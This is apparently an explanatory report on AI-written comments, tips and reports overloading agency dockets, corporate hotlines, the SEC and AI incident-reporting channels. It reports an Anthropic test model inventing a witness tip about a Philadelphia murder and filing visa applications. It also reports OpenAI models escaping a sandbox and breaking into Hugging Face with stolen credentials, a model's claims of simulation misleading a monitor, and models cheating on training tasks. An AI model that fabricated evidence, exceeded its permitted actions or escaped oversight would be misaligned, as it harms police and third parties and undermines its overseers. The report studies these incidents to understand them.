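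IRS officials said that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them, because a model words each comment differently even when people are making the same point. A second proposal, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, received 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates.

One person reading the comments on digital assets at two minutes each would need about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. Yet the officials said the volume had not substantially delayed either rule and they had enough staff at the time. The IRS issued the first part of the digital-asset rule in July 2024, less than a year after proposing it. The 45,000 comments were therefore a burden but not an overload, at least for a large agency with enough staff. The officials could not say how many of the comments a model had written, because they have no way to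 identify them.

The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, and it helped with the digital-asset docket. But officials had used it for only about five proposed rules. They sometimes found it slower than reading by hand, because someone has to upload the comments and set up accounts. The GAO recommended that the IRS write a policy for mass comments, including those that people write with AI. The Treasury, the IRS's parent department, disagreed, saying that its guidelines already reflected long experience and were deliberately flexible. The GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

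### Dockets with little machine-written text

Many proposed rules have not drawn a flood of AI-generated comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the comments from two FCC proceedings, 61 on replacing old telephone networks and 83 on satellite licensing, through Pangram, the AI-text detector that ICLR's critics had used. Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human, two as fully machine-written, and 11 as showing some sign of AI. The think tank had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the post, and said so at the top.

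This is weak evidence about mass campaigns, as the post acknowledges. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which had experts to write them and little to gain from sending 1,000 versions. The detector may also have missed some machine-written text. The results do suggest that models haven't yet displaced lawyers in technical proceedings, though lawyers may use them for parts of a filing. In a comment from the satellite company Embratel, Pangram classed the passages on foreign ownership and financial guarantees as human, and found signs of AI mainly in later sections with more routine arguments.

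### Help for people who can't hire a lawyer

A company like Embratel can pay someone to find the paragraph of a proposal that affects it and explain what is wrong with it, but the owner of a small shop that accepts cryptocurrency probably can't. In the past, she might have signed a form letter saying that the rule was too burdensome, which an agency can answer in a line. With a language model, she can ask which parts of a long proposal apply to her, describe how her shop keeps records, and send a comment explaining that the rule would require information she never receives, which the agency has to address if she is right.

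The best argument against treating AI-written comments as noise is that notice and comment exists to tell officials things they don't know. A member of Congress who supported a bill on mass comments made part of this argument in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, calling it "a really good thing" that commenting online had become easier.

More substantive comments also mean more work for the agency. It can answer 5,000 form letters together, but if 5,000 shopkeepers each describe a different practical problem, it has to consider every one. A model may also invent a cost estimate or a study, which officials will have to check. It is still unclear how often AI produces a useful comment rather than a longer version of a form letter. The digital-asset docket would be a good place to study this. Researchers could compare comments from commenters who mentioned AI with the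 rest, and see how many in each group raised a point that the IRS answered in the final rule.

### What agencies could do

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations for handling mass comments. It suggested that agencies use software to find duplicates, and either post one example of an identical letter or state how many copies they received. It also recommended flagging computer-generated comments.

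ACUS defined these as comments for which software replaces both the human writer and the human who contacts the agency. Letters fit the definition if a script files 10,000 of them by itself. The shopkeeper's comment doesn't, because she sends it herself. Neither do the letters from a campaign whose members each ask a chatbot for one and submit it. The definition therefore protects people who use AI for help, but it leaves out much of the text that IRS officials found laborious.

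Congress is considering similar rules. On 22 July 2026, a House committee voted 24 to 19 to send an amended Comment Integrity and Management Act to the full House, which was still the latest step in August (LegiScan, *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, 2026). An amendment drafted for the committee's meeting would make agencies label mass comments so that people and software can recognise them, and give agencies a year to adopt policies on computer-generated comments (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 2024 version would have let agencies post a representative sample of a mass mailing if they also published the count.

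Labels and samples work well for copies but less well when a model has written every letter differently, because an official has to recognise a mass mailing before labelling it. They also don't show whether the people named on the letters agreed to send them. The Southern California district is considering a secure comment portal, but any identity check could discourage people who need to stay anonymous. Asking people to confirm their comments by email is gentler, but it would have discarded nearly every comment in the district's case, where only two of the 172 people it contacted confirmed that they had written.

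An agency could also use a language model to group comments by argument instead of wording. That would handle the differently worded letters, but it carries a legal risk. If the model files the engineer's letter about the missing part under "general opposition" and nobody reads it, the agency has failed to consider a significant comment. Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions in which agencies relied on AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a concern that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend.

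Tired officials can also misfile comments, so the software's mistakes should be compared with theirs. Staff could reduce the risk by reading several randomly chosen comments from each group and keeping a record of how the software sorted them. The IRS had no such tool, and its lawyers told the GAO in February 2026 that they would have to assess whether AI analysis meets the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act before the agency used one. An agency is more likely to find out about a mistake than the owner of a private inbox, because comments on regulations.gov are public and a company that wants to overturn a rule can pay lawyers to search them for a good point that the agency didn't answer.

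## What happened to tip lines and whistleblower programmes outside AI?

Police tip lines and company hotlines keep what they receive private to protect both the people who write and the people they accuse. Someone who thinks their tip was overlooked therefore usually can't point to a public record and go to court, as a company can when it thinks an agency overlooked its comment. If someone screening tips throws out a true one, the sender may never find out, and nobody else can check.

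A single true tip can matter more than thousands of false ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases their information helped it win, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an award of about $2 million to someone who alerted staff to a possible investment fraud while it was still going on. Because awards are capped at 30%, the SEC must have collected at least about $6.7 million. Divided among the roughly 27,000 tips that whistleblowers sent that year, that is almost $250 a tip, enough for a couple of hours of a lawyer's time on each. One good case could therefore justify reading all 27,000 carefully, even if the rest were worthless. But the SEC can't spend penalties on hiring more readers, so its staff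 still have to choose which tips to read carefully.

The sender may also need to stay anonymous, which rules out many defences that other channels use. The organisers of the ICML conference could punish reviewers who broke its rules because they knew the reviewers' names and had the reviewers' own papers under submission. Tip line staff who don't know who sent a tip can't check the sender's record or limit how many tips each person sends, and they can't ask follow-up questions if the sender left no contact details.

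### Machine-written complaints to company hotlines

Many large companies have a hotline where employees and outsiders can report misconduct. Compliance officers, who make sure the company obeys the law, read the reports. In August 2026, S-RM's *From whistleblower to threat actor* described a wave of false complaints to these hotlines from people using chatbots. The complaints are long, vague and implausible, though the details the chatbot invents look plausible at first. Some people send one complaint after another. The complaints mostly go to big companies with well-known consumer brands or a controversy around their business.

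S-RM is a consultancy that sells investigations of such complaints, so it benefits when companies worry about them. It writes that "a significant proportion" of AI-assisted reports are spurious or malicious but gives no numbers. Its account is good evidence that some compliance teams have this problem, but it can't show how common the problem is or how much it has grown.

Honest employees use chatbots too. S-RM says the result can be a long complaint in legal language that contains little about what happened and sometimes makes a serious matter look less serious. For example, an accounts clerk who saw her manager change the date on an invoice might ask a chatbot to make her report sound professional, not knowing that two plain sentences would serve her better. She gets four pages about governance and fiduciary duty that don't mention the invoice until page three. A compliance officer who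 has learned to associate that style with cranks may stop reading on page one.

S-RM advises companies not to dismiss a report because of how it reads. People facing retaliation often use extreme and emotional language, and if a company rejects an allegation that later proves true, the rejection can look like a cover-up. Whoever handles the report should reply promptly, ask for details, and check whether the people and suppliers it names exist and whether the allegation is possible.

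One of S-RM's clients received a claim that someone was diverting raw materials from its factory to make illegal drugs. The client compared the chemicals it bought with a list of known drug ingredients and ruled out drug production. The check was quick because the client already had its purchasing records, which a regulator would have had to ask for. The client kept investigating the case as a possible theft. S-RM thought the original complaint looked like the first step in an extortion attempt. The client sent a careful reply, and the sender stopped writing.

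Persistent senders are harder to deal with. A company can block an email account, but the sender can open another. S-RM stopped one person by filtering for a distinctive misspelling of "corrupt", which wouldn't work on someone who lets a language model write the message. Trying to identify the sender is risky, because whistleblower laws may treat that as retaliation even when the company has found the allegations baseless. S-RM recommends short, formulaic replies, and no further contact once a reasonable investigation has found nothing. That may well discourage nuisance senders, but an honest employee whose first report was badly written would get the same treatment.

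### Invented allegations sent to hundreds of companies

Before chatbots could write a convincing complaint, a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore sent companies invented ones to measure how they respond to hotline reports. One anonymous email, which companies began receiving on 4 June 2021, said a senior employee had admitted to insider trading (trading shares on confidential information). Others alleged collusion, accounting fraud and kickbacks.

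Compliance Week, a trade publication, reconstructed the episode from interviews. Carrie Penman of NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies, estimated that 200 to 300 companies received the false claims. The university wouldn't give a number.

One company became suspicious immediately because the email described a conversation behind closed doors, and its office had been shut for months during the pandemic. Others believed the claim and told their compliance teams to investigate. Susan Muck, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, received the email from one client and then, within three or four hours, an identical one from another client in a different industry. She guessed it was part of a mass mailing and warned other law firms. By the end of the weekend, several more companies had asked their lawyers about similar claims. Many people assumed the emails were an attempt to plant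 malicious software or steal passwords.

Two months later, the student emailed the companies to say that the claims were fictitious and had deliberately contained too little detail to require an investigation. Penman said this reasoning was wrong because a company that doesn't know who did something serious, or when, will often investigate everything. To follow up a vague claim of insider trading, it may hire forensic auditors to copy electronic records and search employees' trades for suspicious patterns. Muck said this would mean searching through a large amount of material for evidence that didn't exist.

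According to Compliance Week, a phone call to an outside lawyer can cost about $1,000, and a full investigation can cost tens or even hundreds of thousands. Nobody has published what the companies actually spent, but as an illustration, if 250 companies had only made one call each, the total would have been $250,000. If one in ten had also spent $50,000 on an investigation, it would have been $1.5 million. Penman said NAVEX itself spent three or four weeks dealing with the problem.

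The hoax may also have made it harder for real whistleblowers to report. As a precaution, companies were advised to take hotline reports by phone instead of online. An employee who is willing to fill in a form might not want to describe her boss's conduct aloud to a stranger.

This was close to an experiment in sending many companies a false but serious allegation. Its results are incomplete because the university ended the study and promised not to use the data. Most of the companies known to have responded called a lawyer or a hotline provider. Others may have deleted the email, which would have saved them money this time but would have been a mistake if the allegation had been true.

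Muck recognised the hoax because the two emails were identical. Someone repeating it in 2026 could have a language model write a different allegation for each company, using details from the company's website and the names of its real executives. Muck would then have had little reason to connect her two clients' cases. The closed office might still have exposed the sender at one company, but a sender can avoid such mistakes by being vaguer, which also makes the allegation harder to investigate.

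An earlier study took more care to limit the harm. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, sent anonymous enquiries to a random sample of 250 large American companies. The enquiries described hypothetical situations involving false accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and accused nobody. Soltes wrote in the published paper, quoted by Compliance Week, that he had designed them so that a company was unlikely to be able to start a costly investigation without more information. He never told the companies about the study, so outsiders can't check how much work it caused.

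Soltes found that several hotlines didn't work or put other obstacles in the way of people who wanted to make a report. A hotline that nobody can reach has no backlog, and its owner could mistake the lack of reports for good behaviour. The owner can send a test report to check that the hotline works, and can tell staff it was a test before they hire any lawyers.

### More fraud suits and more tips to the SEC

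Official counts of whistleblower filings in the United States have risen sharply, though it isn't clear how much AI contributed. The Justice Department counted 1,297 new private suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, up 32% from 980 the year before. This law lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. The government has to investigate each claim and decide whether to take over the case, so every suit adds to its lawyers' workload.

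A chatbot could have helped with some of those suits by drafting a complaint or searching public billing records for odd patterns. But most courts won't let people bring one without a lawyer, and a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds has good reason to turn down a weak one. That makes these suits much harder to produce in bulk than hotline complaints. The government also sought more of them in May 2025, when the Justice Department encouraged private suits against recipients of federal money that break civil rights law. The annual count doesn't distinguish between suits that AI made possible and those people would have filed anyway.

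The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, and about half came from whistleblowers. Its staff shrank over the same period, though published accounts differ on how much. With more submissions and fewer staff, the agency has less time for each submission unless software makes up the difference.

According to the SEC, two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 whistleblower tips it received in a year (44%), an average of about 16 a day each. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. If someone at the SEC spent ten minutes on each tip, the 12,000 would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The commission's report doesn't mention AI, and people could send repetitive complaints in large numbers long before language models, so the two may not have needed AI to do this.

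Those two people can't explain the record, because they sent about 2,000 fewer tips in 2025 than in 2024. The total still rose, so submissions from everyone else must have grown by more than that. Chatbots may account for some of the growth, but so may market swings or new kinds of fraud. Researchers could learn more by comparing tips from several years to see whether they have become longer and more alike in style while containing fewer facts that staff can check.

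The SEC can do less about people who send many tips than about people who make frivolous award claims. It can permanently bar someone from its whistleblower programme for making three or more such claims, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. The commission says these claims "drain resources" and delay the review of better ones. But the rule doesn't cover a person who sends 6,000 tips and never asks for an award.

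Estimating the SEC's confirmed rate from its awards would make the tips look much worse than they are. The commission made awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 tips that arrived that year. But awards usually come years after the tip, and only when the case ends in large penalties. The SEC also refuses an award when its staff already had the information or didn't use it. Many genuine reports therefore never earn an award.

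### Automated tips about child abuse

Some companies overload investigators with reports while trying to obey the law. American online services must report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes the reports to the police. Child-abuse investigators have testified that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent them unusable tips from automated detection. Meta has defended its reporting and pointed to its record of cooperating with the police.

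The law gives companies a strong reason to report too much. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first offence and up to $1 million for later ones. It faces no comparable fine for sending a useless report, and the law shields it from most lawsuits over what it sends. If a company thinks withholding a doubtful item carries a one-in-a-million chance of the $850,000 fine, the expected fine is 85 cents, which is probably more than the cost of filing the report with software.

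A company could send fewer useless tips by having employees review doubtful items first, but it would have to pay for that work. If it sends everything, the police have to sort the tips themselves. Each tip may also take them more work, because in parts of the United States they need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

Investigators could tell each company which of its tips were usable, and the law could require reports to contain enough information to act on. This would suit the channel better than requiring a deposit or limiting the number of reports, which could lead a company to hold back evidence of child abuse. Because Meta is so large, improving its software alone could improve a very large number of tips at once.

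### The invented murder tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Posing as a witness, it invented a memory of "seeing someone matching the description" near the street where the murder had happened.

Anthropic ran an automated test in which a model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information. The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably have understood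 that inventing evidence about a murder was destructive, but the model either didn't make that connection or ignored it.

Two things about the tip might have made a careful reader suspicious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic noted the web page gave no description of a suspect for anyone to match. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Neither proves that the tip was false. A real witness could have heard a description on the news, and a frightened one might leave those fields empty and forget that the police then couldn't reply.

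*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never went to the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it. No detective received it. Officials haven't explained why it was marked as spam. If the filter detected something technical about the submission, it worked well. If it flagged the message for being short, vague and anonymous, it may also be discarding tips from nervous witnesses. The police could find out by reading a few hundred other messages marked as spam.

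On 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had been unaware of the incident until the company told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report.

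The police therefore had evidence of an AI model misbehaving for almost three months without knowing it. The same thing had happened to the moderator of the German wiki, who removed the OpenAI agents' edits as spam. Treating the messages as junk was sensible in both cases, but it also hid the fact that a company had lost control of a test. If the tip had been labelled as the output of an automated Anthropic test, the police could have complained within days.

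*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and says the cases found so far had little effect on the outside world. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A detective would have had to do the same work whatever the model's reasons were, though those reasons matter for understanding the model. Anthropic shut down the test and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

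The one false tip in the Philadelphia case couldn't overload a police force, but it wasn't the only time an Anthropic model filled in a government form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that another test model sent the State Department 20 visa applications through a public web page, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and learned where they had come from only when Anthropic told it in October. The White House then said that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. Its statement gave no penalty for failing to comply.

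## Could the reporting of AI incidents be overloaded?

As of December 2026, there is no known case of machine-written reports overloading a channel for AI incidents. The risk is inferred from what happened to bug bounties, peer review and company hotlines. This inference is hard to test because the official channels are new and have published almost nothing about what they receive.

### Who may report, and who has to read

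California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Members of the public can also report these incidents, through a portal linked from the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page.

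The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the same distinction. New York uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted an incident reporting requirement.

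Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. The act separately requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national regulators. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027, so national regulators probably won't receive many of these reports soon.

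Two public collections of AI incidents don't rely on a legal duty to report. The editors of the AI Incident Database normally want a link to a published account of each incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

Developers also have their own forms and email addresses. SB 53 requires them to publish a way for "a natural person" to contact them, but it doesn't set a deadline for replies or require anyone to read the messages. The figures developers publish tend to cover enforcement. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists statistics on banned accounts, appeals and police requests, but these don't show how many people wrote in about a danger.

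| Channel | Who may report | What counts | Deadline | Who reads | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Developers must, the public may | Critical safety incident | 15 days for developers | Office of Emergency Services | None yet, first yearly report due from January 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers must, the public may | Same as California | 72 hours for developers | Department of Financial Services | First yearly report due from January 2028 |
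| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force | Developers of the most capable models must | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | None known |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near-harm involving an AI system | None | Its editors | More than 1,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software collects news articles | Incidents and hazards in the news | None | Mostly software | Running totals |
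| Developers' own forms | Users and researchers | Each company decides | Each company decides | Company staff | Mostly enforcement figures |

The yearly reports from California and New York will cover only incidents that each state's office has reviewed. If California's office received 5,000 public reports and opened none, it could truthfully publish an account of a few incidents reported by developers and leave out the rest. Journalists couldn't get the unread reports through public records requests, because the state's law exempts them, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect.

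### A few companies or the whole public

When only a handful of companies must report, the regulator knows every sender and can phone them with questions, so junk from strangers is a small problem. The bigger worry is that companies will choose what to report based on their own interests.

A company can underreport because it decides whether an incident meets the definition and may be the only one that knows about it. By late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed a model getting out of a test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of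 being caught and fined the maximum for a first failure, its expected fine is $10,000, which is small compared with what it could lose in a lawsuit prompted by the report.

A more cautious legal department might report too much, as online services do with suspected child abuse material. New York's 72-hour deadline could encourage this. The period can start as soon as a company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so some reports will arrive before anyone has worked out what happened. Both states let developers file an amended report later, which gives officials a second document to read.

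A company could also hide a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. If a developer filed 500 reports in a month and each took two hours to review, California's office would need 1,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. The office must review developers' reports but is allowed to skip the public's, so it would probably spend less time on the public's reports, including any about the same developer. No evidence suggests that a company has tried this. The regulator would know which company was responsible. New York could also hire more reviewers, because it can charge large developers for its office's running costs.

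The public side of California's portal has much the same weaknesses as a company hotline. The law requires the form to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A chatbot can fill in these fields within seconds, and none of them requires evidence. An honest user may find the form harder to complete, because outsiders rarely know how a developer uses its models internally. The law sets only a minimum, so the office could ask for more, such as a copy of the conversation.

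Unlike an agency with a docket of comments, California's office can legally leave the public's reports unread, so an overload might not create a visible backlog. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces at the start.

The public databases are partly protected because they rely on published accounts. Anyone planting a false incident has to get an article online first, though a language model can write the article too. The OECD's monitor also has to detect when 50 articles describe one event, which is harder when software has reworded them.

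### One break-in and two definitions

A channel's volume depends heavily on what its owner counts as an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED, this happened while OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.

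California's definition has four parts:

| Part of the definition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and death or injury results | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Far too small: the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
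| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only deception during a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore have argued that the fourth part applied, but would still have had to show that exploiting a software flaw was a "deceptive technique" and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

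Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After the break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general investigated anyway and sued the company in November, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He could do that because the break-in was public. A similar break-in that the victim never noticed might have stayed secret without violating the reporting rule.

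The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that an incident without physical damage falls outside that wording. But the Commission's guidelines extend the definition to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". An incident in which models break through their developer's network and into another company's database would probably qualify. Developers could therefore have to report the same event in the EU but not in California.

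A slightly broader definition of a reportable incident would not necessarily produce more reports than regulators could handle. If California had required a report whenever a model got into someone else's computer systems without permission, the known cases from the first seven months of 2026 would have produced at least five reports, one from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. An office with two or three staff could have read them all carefully.

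The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours during a single break-in. If monitoring software had filed a report for each action, the office would have received more than 17,000 true reports about the same event. A regulator that accepts automated reports from developers needs a rule for grouping related events before anyone reads them.

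### How Anthropic screened 481 million transcripts

Someone at a developer has to notice an incident before the company can report it. Developers keep transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan roughly 141,000 of its transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported three incidents from that scan on 30 July.

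That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August, while it was gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched much more widely:

| Stage | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 481 million | Scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses |
| Second | 9.2 million (1.9%) | Review by Claude, Anthropic's language model |

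The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is one incident for every 120 million transcripts screened, or one for every 2.3 million that reached the second stage. At two minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 307,000 hours for the second stage, or more than 150 years of full-time work for one person. A company that screens on this scale has to let software reject almost all the transcripts.

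The first search found three of the four incidents now known, but four cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate. The wider search can't prove that there were only four, because its first stage would discard any transcript that lacked the signs it was looking for, and its second stage depended on Claude's judgement. Anthropic also tested some newer monitors on the three incidents from July and found that they would have missed one. In that transcript, the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, which suggests that a persuasive account can mislead an automated reader as it can a compliance officer.

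Some alerts still go to people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The post doesn't include the number of alerts people receive, which would help readers judge whether they can keep up.

The same post describes a human review stage that did fall behind. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of simulated tasks, and automated monitors flag tasks that are broken or that a model can pass by cheating. A person then decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026 the company was creating tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the tasks used to train its main models, and it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze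 it flagged more than 10% of those tasks and put them back only after fixing them.

Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say how many, or whether the reviewers were tired, careless or short of information. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

This is the closest documented case to an overloaded channel for reporting AI incidents, but the flags came from the company's own monitors and concerned faulty exercises, not harm to outsiders. Many of the flags were correct, so rejecting bad ones more effectively would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic could also stop producing the tasks that caused the flags, whereas a regulator such as California's office can't stop the public from using chatbots.

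### How aviation handles about 100,000 reports a year

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses, and in recent years they have sent roughly 100,000 reports a year. At least two analysts read each one. If each reading took five minutes, two readings per report would take almost 17,000 hours a year, the work of eight or nine full-time people. NASA can manage this because the analysts study only some of the reports in depth.

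The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation and pays for the system, generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if that person reports it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It gives a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude a good reason to file a report, without rewarding a stranger who invents a flight.

NASA also knows who is writing. Reporters give their name and phone number on a part of the form that NASA later removes and returns to them, and an analyst can call them before then. The system therefore protects reporters' identities without accepting every report anonymously. Someone could still submit a false report written by a language model, but an analyst can question the reporter or compare the account with other reports of the same event.

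An AI regulator could copy the phone call and the promise of confidentiality. The protection from penalties would be harder to copy. It might encourage engineers at AI companies to report their own mistakes, but it wouldn't give the same incentive to an ordinary user who received dangerous advice from a chatbot, because that user has no licence to lose.

### A vulnerability database that fell behind

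The US National Vulnerability Database shows that an official registry can fall behind even when most entries are true. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, takes flaws that already have a CVE number and adds details such as a severity score and the products affected. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

In February 2024 NIST cut back most of this work, citing growth in software and a change in support from other agencies, and thousands of entries piled up. By March 2025 its staff were back to their old pace, but submissions had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. In 2025 NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries, more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones arrived, leaving it roughly 6,000 further behind.

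This backlog began with a loss of capacity in early 2024, well before the rise in accurate AI-assisted reports at curl. Junk reports didn't cause it. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers had accepted each flaw before NIST received it, so a better filter would have removed little. AI tools will probably add to the load.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw promptly. It gave priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. The rest stay in the database without the extra details. A hospital that depends on a less common program may have to assess a flaw itself, but it can still find the entry and see that NIST hasn't analysed it. But if California's office leaves a report from the public unread, nobody outside the government can look it up, and the law doesn't require the office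 to tell the sender that it wasn't read.

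## What do whistleblowers at AI companies need from an inbox?

Most members of the public who report a chatbot know only what they saw in their conversations with it, but an employee of the developer may also know how the model behaved in tests and what her managers left out of the published results. She can write to a government office or to her employer, and a few independent groups will advise her before she does.

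### Where an insider can write

The European Commission's AI Office runs a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Other people have to identify themselves and use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains.

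California's SB 53, the law behind the state's incident portal, has a whistleblower section, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the reporter monthly updates and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in a report.

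*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection under California's SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing, and doesn't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who write to the state. But any employee may report a breach of the law, including a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

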